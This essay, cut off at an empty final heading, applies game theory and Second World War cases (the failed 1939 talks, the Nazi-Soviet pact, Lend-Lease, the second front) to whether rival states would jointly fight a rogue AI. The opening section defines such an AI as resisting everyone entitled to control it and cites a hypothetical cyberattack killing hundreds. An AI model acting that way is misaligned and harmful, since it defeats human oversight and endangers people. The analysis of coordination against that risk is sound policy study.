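# When rival powers face a shared threat: historical cases of cooperation and defection, and what they suggest about a rogue AI

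## What does it mean for rivals to act together against a shared threat?

States that compete for power sometimes face a danger that would hurt all of them, such as a conquering army or an epidemic, and sometimes they have fought it together. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) lists several examples. Athens and Sparta stood together against Persia in 481–479 BC, Spain and Venice fought the Ottoman Empire from 1571 to 1573, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, and its list covers only coalitions that did form.)

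A danger to both sides gives each a reason to help, but these coalitions are still hard to explain. Whatever one side does against the danger usually protects the other too, so each also has a reason to leave the effort to the other. Rivals have a further reason to hold back, because soldiers and money used in the common fight won't be available for the contest both expect afterwards.

The puzzle bears on AI because more than one power builds advanced systems, and a system that escaped control could spread across borders. American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the top models, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank, and the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that an incident may begin in a single state, but that dealing with a system entrenched around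 the world would take either coordination or uninvited action on other countries' territory. Each government would know its own networks best, so the defence might depend on whether the powers pool information and force. MIRI argues that a danger this large ought to bring Washington and Beijing together, but the tendency to leave the burden to others doesn't obviously disappear when the stakes rise.

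### The terms

*Rivals* are states that expect to compete with each other for power or security after the present danger has passed, as Spain and Venice did in the Mediterranean. A *shared threat* is a danger that would seriously harm both, whether or not both recognise it. A smallpox outbreak on one side of a border threatens people on the other side even before they have heard of it.

*Joint action* means that rivals make sacrifices to counter the threat and that each side's steps depend on the other's, as when Spain and Venice combined their fleets to win the Battle of Lepanto. Statements of concern don't count. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "cooperation" more broadly, to include the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common aims for AI without taking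 on any joint work.

*Defection* is withholding or withdrawing a contribution that joint action needs, or using the shared threat against the rival. A government that bans mask exports during a pandemic defects openly. *Concealed defection* is secretly breaking a commitment while publicly keeping up the joint effort. For example, a government might announce that it has destroyed its stocks of a virus but keep a few vials in an undeclared laboratory. A *separate deal* is a private arrangement between one rival and the threat, at the other rival's expense. An invader might offer one of two neighbours peace and some of the other's land.

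A *rogue AI* is an AI system that acts against the wishes of everyone entitled to control it and resists attempts to stop it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a system's cyberattack takes down critical infrastructure and causes hundreds of deaths before governments shut down and delete every copy. The definition excludes an AI system that one state aims at another, because that system is a weapon. It also excludes what Gruetzemacher calls accidental loss of control, for instance when many systems interact too fast for people to supervise but none is working against its operators.

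### Letting the other side pay

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gave the standard account of why allies contribute less than their common interest requires. Defence against a common enemy is a collective good because states that don't pay for it still benefit, and protecting one more member costs little or nothing extra. A state that weighs only its own costs and benefits will therefore buy too little defence.

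In this example with made-up numbers, states A and B can each help or stay out. A state that helps loses 3, but its contribution makes both states safer by an amount worth 2 to each. Each cell lists A's result first.

| | B helps | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A stays out** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B helps, A gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 by helping and 2 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets 2 − 3 = −1 by helping and 0 by staying out. A therefore does better by staying out in either case. The same is true for B, so both stay out and get 0, although each would get 1 if both helped. Economists call this *free-riding*, and game theorists call the pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

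Smaller allies tend to free-ride on larger ones. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values defence more, and once it has bought as much as it wants, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have bought alone. In the simplest version of their model, Little Atlantis then contributes nothing. Their figures for NATO in 1964 fit the idea loosely: the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%, but Portugal, one of the poorest members, spent 7.7%. More than twenty years later, *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* still described the meaning of the free-rider charge against America's allies as very much in doubt.

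Olson and Zeckhauser also allow for an important exception. In all-out war, a state may put everything that an ally's help frees up into still more defence, and the tendency towards lopsided burdens then disappears. Their example is Britain between 1941 and 1944, which kept up its war effort as American strength on the Allied side grew.

### Weakest-link tasks

The first table assumes that contributions add up, so that half the effort brings half the safety, but many dangers don't work that way. In a *weakest-link task*, the least effort made anywhere sets the result. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) uses the economist Jack Hirshleifer's example of a round island behind a dike, where the lowest stretch determines how safe every islander is. Disease eradication comes close to this, since one infected country can reinfect all the others. *Rethinking malaria* repeats the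 phrase "ping-pong smallpox" for this problem.

Suppose that helping still costs 3, but that safety, now worth 4 to each state, arrives only if both help.

| | B helps | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A stays out** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Neither state is tempted to free-ride any longer, because the other achieves nothing by working alone. If A is certain that B will help, A does best by helping. But if A thinks B will help with probability *p*, helping brings A 4*p* − 3 on average, which is better for A than staying out only when *p* is above 75%. Two states that both want the job done can still fail to do it because each doubts that the other will help.

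Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious this is in practice. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that the weakest-link rule makes shortfalls considerably milder, and that disasters bring out unselfish behaviour because survival may then depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the weakest-link rule in the laboratory, and their results strongly confirmed the prediction that people free-ride least on weakest-link tasks.

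In other experiments, groups have coordinated poorly. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) describes a game in which each member of a group picks a number from 1 to 7, and players' earnings depend on their own pick and the smallest pick in the group. Everyone does best if all pick 7, which earns each player 130. But a player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns only 10, and picking 1 guarantees 70. Over repeated rounds, the average pick falls below 2 and the minimum soon gets close to 1.

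Small doubts are enough to produce the slide. In a group of eight, a player who moves up from 1 to 2 earns 80 if none of the other seven picks 1, and 60 if any of them does. The move therefore raises the player's expected earnings only if the chance that none of the others picks 1 is above 50%. If each of them has a 10% chance of picking 1, the chance that none does is about 48%.

The two sets of results are probably compatible. Harrison and Hirshleifer used a sequential procedure, in which one player chooses after another has moved. In the table above, B does best by helping once it has seen A help, and A can count on this, so both would help. Group size may also matter, since two states have fewer partners to doubt than eight players do.

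Inequality creates a different problem. A state too poor to maintain its stretch of a shared dike leaves everyone less safe, so the others have to pay for the upkeep. Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that, in theory, free-riding should not have hindered this kind of assistance. Eradicating smallpox brought worldwide benefits of more than 400 times the cost, yet the effort was hard to finance and very nearly failed. A related problem arises when the last infected country gains too little from finishing the job, although the world as a whole gains from it. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* treats this as a case for incentives or penalties aimed at that country.

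Pure weakest-link tasks are uncommon. Arce and Sandler think that in most real cases effort above the minimum still does some good, as in protecting computer networks against viruses. Some dangers need no joint action. An article in Resources gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. A single best effort would deflect it, and one country would have enough reason to pay for that by itself.

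### Scarce means

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual economic distinction between rivalrous goods, where one party's use leaves less for others, and non-rivalrous goods, where it doesn't. A warning about an attack is non-rivalrous, because the sender can share it with a rival and remain just as well informed. *Scarce means* are rivalrous supplies that both sides need against the threat, such as doses of vaccine.

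Two states can each share a stock worth 4 or try to grab it. If both share, each gets 2. If only one grabs, it gets all 4. If both grab, the bidding war costs each of them 1.

| | B shares | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **A grabs** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Grabbing leaves a state better off whatever the other side does, as staying out did in the first table. But it harms the partner more directly than free-riding, which leaves the partner's own efforts intact, because it takes away something the partner needed.

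Scarcity and a weakest-link task can occur together, so that states have reasons both to grab supplies and to share them. Suppose that an unprotected rival will send the infection back, reducing the payoff of the state that took everything by 3. Grabbing alone now yields 4 − 3 = 1, which is worse than the 2 from sharing, so two states that trust each other will keep sharing. Two states that don't will both grab, since a state facing a rival that grabs still gets 1 from grabbing and 0 from sharing. The outcome depends a good deal on whether governments believe that the rival's exposure will eventually hurt them too, and how soon.

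### Five questions

The tables are based on the assumptions that both governments see the same numbers and that nothing carries over into the rivalry afterwards. Neither assumption is safe with real rivals. The following five questions cover what the tables leave out.

1. *Did both sides see the threat as theirs at the same time?* A state that sees no danger has no reason to pay. It may also blame the wrong party. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND, in which participants played senior American security officials during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. The responses they favoured were incompatible with one another, depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

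2. *Did helping the rival cost the helper safety or power?* In the first two tables joint action is worth 1 to each state, so any later loss greater than 1 wipes out the gain. Bucknall and colleagues list ways in which work on AI safety could bring such a loss: it might improve the rival's systems, expose secrets, or let a partner plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. The price is sometimes low. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information.

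3. *Could each check what the other did?* On a weakest-link task, seeing the other side help may be all the reassurance a state needs. Where contributions simply add up, a single look changes nothing, because B still prefers a free ride after watching A pay. Checking helps there only if the two will meet again and A can answer defection by withdrawing its own help. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first.

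4. *Could either gain from a separate deal with the threat, or from using it?* An offer worth more than 1 to A would break up the joint effort in the weakest-link table. B doesn't need proof of such an offer, either. A suspicion that puts the chance of A's help below 75% has the same effect.

5. *Was there an agreed point at which the job was done?* MIRI observes that coalitions last only as long as their threat, and that members start planning for the aftermath while the fight is still on. Without an agreed finish, one side may stop early or suspect the other of prolonging the effort for its own ends. A finish that everyone can see coming has a drawback too, since the fear of losing the partner's future help fades as the end approaches.

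Four episodes from the past century are useful to compare because the dangers and the means of fighting them differed so much. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union fought the Axis, a group of governments that could make offers of their own. Smallpox eradication during the Cold War was close to a pure weakest-link task, because the virus could spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it, and nobody could negotiate with it. Counterterrorism after 2001 depended on secret intelligence, which a state can share and still possess, though at some risk to the source. COVID-19 crossed borders easily, but vaccines were in short supply, and a dose used in one country was unavailable to every other.

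## Why did the alliance against Hitler form only in 1941?

In the 1920s, Hitler set out his plans for eastern conquest in *Mein Kampf*. By March 1939, he had absorbed Austria and broken up Czechoslovakia, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had good reason to fear him. They negotiated that spring and summer but failed to agree on an alliance. For most of the next two years, the Soviet Union sold raw materials to Germany, which was at war with Britain.

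Britain, France and the Soviet Union started with little trust in each other. At the Munich conference in September 1938, which excluded the Soviet Union, Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. France had signed a mutual assistance treaty with Moscow in 1935 but never added the military agreement needed to make it usable. In a speech on 10 March 1939, Stalin warned that his country would not pull the western powers' "chestnuts out of the fire" by fighting Germany for them. On the French side, *Public Opinion, the Press, and the Failed Anglo-Franco-Soviet Negotiations of 1939* (Hucker, 2017) describes right-wing newspapers that kept warning that Moscow wanted a general European war to spread revolution.

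### The talks of 1939

In mid-April the Soviet government proposed a three-way alliance that would oblige each member to help the others, with the military and political agreements signed together. Britain had just promised to defend Poland and wanted a looser arrangement in which the Soviet Union would make its own declaration of support. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, disliked communism and feared that a Soviet pact would end any chance of a settlement with Germany or Italy.

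London rejected the proposal on 13 May. Less than two weeks later, under pressure from the French, the press and much of his cabinet, Chamberlain accepted a three-way treaty in principle, on condition that it rest on an article of the League of Nations Covenant. He privately thought this would give the treaty "a temporary character" and let Britain revise it later. Hucker reports that the historian Louise Grace Shaw calls the condition deliberate sabotage, while Keith Neilson thinks it made the alliance easier to accept for Britons hostile to the Soviet Union.

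Britain made further concessions over the summer, agreeing to name the countries the treaty would protect, and then to let the political and military agreements take effect together. The two sides still quarrelled over "indirect aggression". Moscow wanted the treaty to apply if Germany gained control of a Baltic state without invading it, for example through a local takeover. The British worried that a broad definition would draw them into a war that Soviet meddling in the Baltic had started.

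*Molotov a des soupçons*, by the historian Michael Jabara Carley, follows the last stage, the military talks in Moscow, day by day. The British and French missions travelled on a chartered merchant ship that made thirteen knots. Admiral Reginald Drax, who led the British mission, had orders to go very slowly, because the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, thought the Soviet Union could not join the German camp while talks continued. Drax also arrived without written authority to negotiate. The Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, had full powers to sign, but his instructions were to declare any agreement impossible if Soviet troops could not cross Poland and Romania.

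The Soviet Union had no border with Germany, so the Red Army could reach the enemy only through Poland or Romania. On 14 August 1939, Voroshilov asked directly whether Poland would let it in. The French general, Joseph Doumenc, replied that each ally would defend its own territory and ask for help if needed. Voroshilov said that the Poles might ask too late, after they had lost their army. The next day the Soviets offered a hundred divisions. Doumenc had to improvise a response because France had no plans for an offensive to relieve Poland.

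Britain's deputy chiefs of staff largely agreed with Voroshilov. They advised that Poland could not hold out for long unless the Soviets helped from the start, and that Britain should put the strongest possible pressure on Warsaw. But the Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the French ambassador on 18 August that letting the Red Army in would make war inevitable, and that nobody could trust it to give Poland real help. The British ambassador in Warsaw also saw a domestic reason for Poland's refusal. Eastern Poland had large Ukrainian and Belarusian minorities, and he doubted that the political order there could survive the arrival of Soviet troops.

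The alliance would have placed one of its largest burdens on Poland, which was not part of the talks. Britain and France stood to gain a second front against Germany, and the Soviet Union would have met the German army well west of its own border. Poland would have had to admit Soviet troops less than twenty years after fighting a war with the Soviet Union.

### A separate deal with Germany

Both sides were also in contact with Berlin that August. On 3 August Chamberlain's adviser Horace Wilson met the German ambassador, who reported that they had discussed a non-aggression treaty and trade talks. Hitler did not share Chamberlain's enthusiasm. According to Carley, Hitler wanted a free hand against Poland, which the Soviet Union could give him but Britain could not.

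The Soviet Union held talks with Germany while it was also negotiating with the western missions. The table follows Carley's chronology. Vyacheslav Molotov was the Soviet foreign minister and Joachim von Ribbentrop the German one.

| August 1939 | With Britain and France | With Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Molotov asks whether the missions will have full powers | Ribbentrop suggests that the two countries can settle every territorial question from the Black Sea to the Baltic |
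| 11 | The missions reach Moscow | Molotov tells his envoy in Berlin that Germany's list of topics interests him |
| 15 | The missions say they have asked their governments about passage through Poland | Molotov asks whether Germany would sign a non-aggression pact |
| 17 | Voroshilov suspends the talks until he has an answer | Molotov proposes a pact with an attached protocol |
| 21 | Last meeting, still with no answer | Moscow announces a trade agreement |
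| 23 | Poland says that some collaboration is "not excluded" | Ribbentrop arrives in Moscow |

Ribbentrop and Molotov signed the non-aggression pact early on 24 August. A secret protocol put Finland, Estonia, Latvia and eastern Poland in the Soviet sphere of influence, and Lithuania and the rest of Poland in the German one. Michigan State University's *The Secret Protocol* shows that Germany also gave up any political interest in Bessarabia, then part of Romania.

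The pact let Hitler attack Poland without fighting the Red Army. He had told his generals in May that Germany must attack at the first favourable opportunity, and *The Russo-German Alliance* (Rossi, 1949) stresses how firmly German officers believed in fighting on one front at a time. Stalin gained territory and a period of peace. Molotov later said that without the pact Germany would have taken all of Poland, up to the old Soviet frontier. A week before Soviet troops invaded eastern Poland on 17 September, Molotov told the Germans that their victory had come faster than his government expected and that the Red Army wasn't ready yet, according to a summary in ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*.

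Trade between Germany and the Soviet Union was valuable to both. In August 1939 Germany gave the Soviet Union a credit of 200 million Reichsmarks to buy machinery and other equipment. In a second agreement, in February 1940, the Soviet Union promised further oil, grain and raw materials worth 420 to 430 million Reichsmarks. Germany had been importing only about 50 million Reichsmarks' worth of Soviet goods a year in the late 1930s. The supplies were especially important to Germany because Britain was trying to cut off its trade by sea. By then the Soviet Union was helping to supply the state that later invaded it, as well as staying out of the common effort.

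### Could the alliance have formed in 1939?

Carley mostly blames the British and French governments. He argues that Chamberlain never wanted the alliance, went as far as he did only because Parliament and public opinion pushed him, and was not sorry when the talks failed. He accepts that the Soviet position was inflexible but thinks it was justified. Geoffrey Roberts, another historian of Soviet foreign policy, also thinks the three countries missed an opportunity to contain Germany with much smaller losses than they eventually suffered.

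Photiadou (2021), in *Article Review 1052*, finds a later article by Carley one-sided. She points out that Britain conceded several important points, while Halifax complained that the Soviets "had not budged a single inch". Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, admitted that it had perhaps been a mistake to start with minimum terms and stick to them. Stalin had also recently purged his officer corps, which made the Red Army look like a weak partner and his government an erratic one. Photiadou also gives considerable weight to Poland, whose refusal to associate openly with the Soviet Union limited what Britain and France could deliver.

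P. M. H. Bell, whose view Hucker reports, thinks the talks had no real chance because Moscow wanted a sphere of influence in eastern Europe, which the western powers, especially Britain, would not grant. Hucker disagrees and argues that they came very close to granting it in late May. In his account, the Soviets then demanded too much. They read the enthusiastic British and French newspapers, concluded that public opinion would force the two governments to concede more, and raised their demands shortly before that opinion turned against them.

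On a harsher view, Stalin preferred the German offer and used the western missions as cover. Rossi cites the memoirs of Edvard Beneš, the former Czechoslovak president, as evidence that Nazi leaders accepted the Soviet demands on the night of 3–4 August, a week before the missions reached Moscow. The diplomatic records that Carley uses don't fit that view very well. On 3 August the German ambassador in Moscow reported his impression that the Soviet government was determined to sign with Britain and France if they met all its wishes. On 11 August Molotov still wanted to approach Germany's territorial proposals in stages. Stalin's own thinking is less clear, and Carley could not establish whether Molotov had been holding out for the western alliance until Stalin overruled him.

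Delay was probably a major reason the talks failed. When Moscow made its proposal in April, Germany had offered it nothing comparable, and as late as 28 June Molotov was turning down German approaches. By mid-August, Germany was offering territory and peace, while Britain and France were offering a probable war in defence of a country that refused Soviet help. In May, an alliance would have faced less competition from Germany, although the Red Army would still have needed a route to the front.

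### The warnings of 1941

France surrendered in June 1940, and Britain and its empire fought on without another great power as an ally. Hitler was soon planning to invade the Soviet Union, and by the spring of 1941 his preparations were too large to hide.

Winston Churchill, who had replaced Chamberlain in May 1940, sent Stalin a short personal warning in April 1941. British codebreakers had learned that Germany had ordered three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland, then cancelled the move when a coup in Yugoslavia upset its plans in the Balkans. Churchill described the troop movements and left Stalin to infer that Germany was planning to attack. To protect the codebreakers, he attributed the information to a trusted agent, so Stalin could not judge how reliable it was. Soviet spies in Berlin and Tokyo also sent warnings.

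Stalin had reasons to distrust the British message in particular. Britain badly needed another power to enter the war, so it had a motive to set him against Hitler whether or not the warning was true. In May Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland on a peace mission of his own, which fed Soviet fears that London might come to terms with Germany. Stalin also doubted that Hitler would open a second front before the war with Britain was over, and he expected Germany to make demands before any attack. If the warnings were a trap, putting the Red Army on full alert might provoke the war he wanted to postpone. On 14 June the Soviet press published an official statement dismissing rumours of a German attack.

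Stalin was right that the British wanted the Soviet Union in the war, but Britain's warning of a German attack was also true. The pact made the warning easier to dismiss, because believing it meant admitting that the deal with Hitler had failed.

### From invasion to alliance

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Churchill responded in a broadcast that evening. *Churchill and the Two 'Evil Empires'* (2002) quotes his promise that "any man or state who fights on against Nazism will have our aid". He retracted none of his criticism of communism. *Britain's One Aim*, a newspaper report of the speech held by Papers Past, says he also declared that Britain would never negotiate with Hitler. That pledge mattered in Moscow, where a separate peace between Britain and Germany was now the worst danger.

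The two governments made the promise formal on 12 July, when they agreed to help each other and to make no separate armistice or peace. The first joint supply agreement followed in Moscow in early October. Britain and the United States agreed to provide aircraft, tanks and other materials until mid-1942, although the United States was not yet at war.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were now all at war with Germany. On 1 January 1942 they and 23 other governments signed the Declaration by United Nations, which extended the ban on separate peace deals to every signatory.

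The danger from Hitler had been plain for years, but Britain and the Soviet Union joined forces only after he broke his pact with Stalin and invaded. By then France had fallen, and German troops were advancing into the Soviet Union. The two sides had not settled their old disputes, but the invasion left Stalin with no pact to protect. It also made the question of Soviet troops crossing Poland irrelevant for the moment, because the Red Army was fighting on its own soil. The change of prime minister in London doesn't explain the timing, because Churchill, who had called for a Soviet alliance in 1939, had been in office for thirteen months before the invasion without forming one.

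## What did the wartime allies share and withhold, and why did they part?

By January 1942 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were all at war with Germany and had promised not to make peace alone, but the Soviet Union fought largely separately from the other two. British and American generals shared headquarters in the west, while the Red Army took orders only from Moscow. Each side could help the other mainly by sending supplies, sharing information, or attacking somewhere that would draw German troops away. The western powers shared supplies much more freely than secrets, and Stalin waited nearly three years for the attack he wanted most, an invasion of France.

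### Lend-Lease

The United States supplied countries fighting the Axis through a programme called Lend-Lease, which President Franklin Roosevelt extended to the Soviet Union in November 1941. Despite the name, the goods were close to a gift. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1993) explains in *The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945* that Washington could have asked for military information or promises about eastern Europe in return. Roosevelt refused because he thought such conditions would get in the way of helping the Russians fight.

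The allies wrote their promises of aid to the Soviet Union into four successive protocols, which listed exact quantities of each item. According to Robert Coakley's *The Persian Corridor as a Route for Aid to the USSR*, a US Army history, no other country had Lend-Lease commitments of this kind. Deliveries reached only about 75% of the promised amounts under the first two protocols, which ran to June 1943. The United States then exceeded its commitments under the third by 30%.

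| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union ($ million) | 20 | 1,376 | 2,436 | 4,074 | 2,764 |
| US food exports ($ million) | 1 | 165 | 524 | 505 | – |
| US vehicles and parts ($ million) | 13 | 114 | 65 | 316 | – |
| US petroleum products ($ million) | 11 | 9 | 24 | 41 | – |
| US Lend-Lease cargo shipped (million long tons, approximate) | – | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1.6 (January–April) | – |

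The dollar figures are Harrison's, and the rows for particular goods include some that the Soviets bought for cash. The tonnages are rougher. In *Report from Mikoyan to Stalin and Molotov regarding Lend-Lease shipments* (1944), Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet commissar for foreign trade, gave the tonnage sunk each year and its share of all shipments. Dividing the tonnage by the share gives the total shipped that year. *The Trans-Pacific Lend-Lease Shuttle to the Russian Far East 1941-46* (Drent, 2017) puts the total for the whole war at 17.5 million tons. American aid came to $10.67 billion, and Britain added goods worth £312 million, or about $1.26 billion.

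Much of the early aid was weapons, but from 1943 it shifted towards trucks, food, fuel and machinery. Time's *Lend-Lease Arsenal of Democracy* lists 331,000 motor vehicles shipped by the end of 1944, and on some fronts American trucks carried more than half of the Red Army's supplies. Petroleum was a small share of the aid's dollar value, but much of it was high-grade fuel that Soviet refineries struggled to make. In Harrison's archival figures for 1944, deliveries equalled 37% of Soviet output for aircraft fuel, 33% for meat products and 58% for animal fats.

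In 1941 and 1942 tanks and ships were scarce, and any that went to the Soviet Union were unavailable elsewhere. Coakley describes how this left less for an American army still in training and a British army fighting for survival in the Middle East. Shipping was the tightest constraint. In September 1942 the Germans sank about 13 of the 40 cargo ships in an Arctic convoy, and Roosevelt and Churchill cancelled the convoys planned for October and November. The safer route ran through Iran, but its ports and railway could not carry much until Americans took them over and expanded them. Allied planners calculated that the 44 sailings needed to set up this operation would take 110 sailings away from the build-up for an invasion of France, because the voyage to the Persian Gulf was much longer.

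Rivalry added to the delay. The Soviets at first insisted on the Arctic route, partly because it was quicker and partly because they feared a strong British or American position in Iran, near their border. American officials also understood that they were strengthening a future competitor. In an August 1943 assessment quoted by Drent, Roosevelt's committee on Soviet supplies predicted that the Soviet Union "without question" would "dominate Europe on the defeat of the Nazis". The committee concluded that the United States should therefore help all the more, so that the two countries would be on friendly terms.

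### How much did the aid matter?

The historian Alexander Hill makes the strongest case that the early deliveries mattered. In an article for HistoryNet, he estimates that British tanks made up 30 to 40% of the heavy and medium tanks defending Moscow at the beginning of December 1941. The share was that high mainly because the Soviets had so few of these tanks left. They lost about 20,500 tanks of all types between the invasion in June and the end of December, and at the end of November only 205 of the 670 tanks on the Moscow fronts were heavy or medium. Hill's estimate therefore implies about 60 to 80 British tanks, or roughly a tenth of all the tanks there. This fits reasonably well with a British report that about 90 had been in action by 9 December.

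Britain had promised 750 tanks by the end of 1941 and delivered 466. Tank Archives' *Tanks Worth Their Weight in Gold* (2023) gives 877 as the number allocated by then, so almost half had yet to arrive. Hill argues that the tanks that did arrive filled a gap while Soviet factories were moving east and could not replace the army's losses, though he doesn't claim that they saved Moscow.

Soviet writers long dismissed the aid programme as "only 4 per cent" of Soviet production. Harrison traces the number to a book by the wartime planning chief, Nikolai Voznesensky, who compared deliveries of industrial goods with Soviet industrial output. Voznesensky didn't make clear whether he meant 1942–43 or the whole war, and later writers treated the figure as a share of the entire wartime economy. Harrison estimates that net imports, most of them aid, supplied 10% of all the resources available to the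 Soviet economy in 1942, 14% in 1943 and 12% in 1944.

Harrison also estimates what the Soviet Union would have done without aid. Soviet leaders put roughly half of each additional rouble into defence between 1942 and 1944, so he assumes that they would have taken half of any loss from defence too. On that assumption, military spending over the three years would have been about a tenth lower. The other half of the loss would have come out of investment and civilian consumption, in a country where people were already starving to death. Harrison offers this only as an illustration. The calculation assumes that the Soviet economy would have produced just as much without aid, although a weaker army would have recovered less territory. It also leaves out differences in quality, such as how poorly a Soviet horse cart substituted for an American truck.

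Western supplies probably mattered less to Soviet survival in 1941–42 than to the advance that followed. The Red Army stopped the Germans largely with Soviet weapons, but American trucks, radios and rations helped it keep advancing after it turned them back. Harrison thinks that without aid the Soviets might have fought only to a stalemate. Harrison went further in later lecture slides, *World War II* (2019), writing that an unaided Soviet Union "might have collapsed".

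### The second front

Stalin asked for a landing in France within weeks of the German invasion of the Soviet Union. In April 1942 American and British leaders agreed to prepare a full invasion for 1943, and an emergency landing for 1942 in case Soviet collapse was imminent. Molotov visited London and Washington in May and June, and the three governments then announced a "full understanding" on the urgent task of creating a second front in 1942. Churchill had meanwhile told Molotov in a private note that Britain could give no promise.

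The emergency landing would have relied mainly on British troops, and in July the British refused to attempt it. Roosevelt agreed to invade French North Africa instead. Churchill flew to Moscow in August to tell Stalin, who more or less accused the British of cowardice. In May 1943 the western allies put off the main invasion for another year. They finally committed firmly to the invasion at the Tehran conference that November, and Stalin promised to attack in the east at the same time. Both sides kept their word. Western troops landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, and a huge Soviet offensive in Belarus began less than three weeks later.

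During those two years of delay, Soviet soldiers did most of the fighting against the German army. Harrison compares deaths over the whole war:

| | GDP per head in 1940 (1980 international dollars) | Excess war deaths (% of prewar population) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1,440 | 15 |
| Germany | 3,190 | 9 |
| Britain | 3,980 | 0.7 |
| United States | 4,970 | 0.2 |

Moscow could easily read this as defection. Two days after the German invasion, the *New York Times* had quoted Harry Truman, then a senator, as saying that the United States should help whichever side was losing so that Germans and Russians would kill as many of each other as possible. As president, Truman later acknowledged that Lend-Lease had saved American lives by equipping other countries' soldiers. Soviet historians complained that the western allies excused late and incomplete deliveries by citing plans for a second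 front that they had no intention of carrying out.

The record makes a deliberate plan to exhaust the Soviet Union unlikely. American commanders pressed for an early landing in France, and both western governments were using scarce ships to supply the Red Army. In 1942 the Allies lacked landing craft, and German submarines were still sinking ships faster than the shipyards could replace them. A failed landing would also have done little to help on the eastern front. The case for delaying again in 1943 is more debatable, because by then the western Allies had large forces in the Mediterranean and chose to use them in Sicily and Italy.

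Although nobody had planned it, the arrangement suited the western powers. The United States was rich in machinery and the Soviet Union was desperate enough to accept enormous losses, so one supplied equipment and the other supplied most of the soldiers. Harrison says the alliance tended to be most careless with lives where they were valued least. He also quotes the economic historian Alan Milward, who thought that when British crews fought in American tanks, it would have made at least as much sense to bill the United States for the crew as to bill Britain for the tank. The Allies instead recorded the equipment as aid and never put a price on the deaths, so the Soviet Union, which suffered most, appeared in the accounts as the recipient of a subsidy.

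### Intelligence and the bases at Poltava

The historian Bradley F. Smith argued in *Sharing Secrets with Stalin* (1996) that intelligence sharing with Moscow was large and useful to both sides. Most earlier histories had treated it as negligible, or as a one-way flow to the Soviets. According to Kirkus Reviews, Smith held that the exchange continued until the last days of the war. He worked from western archives and had no access to the Russian ones, so his account of the Soviet side is thinner.

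The main risk in sharing intelligence was exposing its source. Britain was reading German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, a secret known as Ultra. The Germans could read some Soviet military codes, so if a Soviet message revealed where a British warning had come from, Germany might change its ciphers and both allies would lose the information. The British therefore passed on summaries of German strength and intentions and attributed them to agents or other unnamed sources.

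The same kind of disguise had made Churchill's warning of April 1941 hard for Stalin to judge. By 1943 Moscow had better ways to check such warnings. That April, Britain told the Soviets that Germany was preparing an attack near Kursk. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who had worked at the British codebreaking centre, gave Moscow decrypted German messages directly. Soviet reconnaissance and partisans also reported the build-up, and the Red Army had dug deep defences by the time the Germans attacked in July. How much the British material added is uncertain, but it was at least consistent with the other intelligence.

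The British expected something in return and were often reluctant to share when they got too little. The Soviets did hand over captured documents and information about German units and equipment, although western officers complained of long waits and restricted access to the front. In December 1943 William Donovan, the head of the American wartime intelligence service, agreed in Moscow that the two countries would station intelligence officers in each other's capitals. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, objected to letting Soviet intelligence officers operate openly in the United States, and Roosevelt stopped the exchange in early 1944. The two countries still shared some reports.

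Closer contact also produced friction. From June 1944 American bombers flying from Italy and Britain landed at Poltava and two other airfields in Ukraine, so they could hit targets deep in German territory without flying all the way back. The Soviets insisted on defending the bases themselves. On the night of 21–22 June German aircraft destroyed more than 40 American bombers on the ground at Poltava, and the Soviet defences shot down none of the attackers. Soviet security officers watched the Americans closely and harassed local women who went out with them.

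In August the Polish resistance rose against the Germans in Warsaw, with the Red Army not far away. The United States asked to use the airfields, one of the few places where American and Soviet forces worked side by side, to drop supplies to the fighters. Stalin refused because the resistance answered to the Polish government in London, which he wanted to keep out of power. In September he allowed one large American supply flight, but by then the Germans had retaken most of the city, and they captured most of the containers.

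### The atomic bomb

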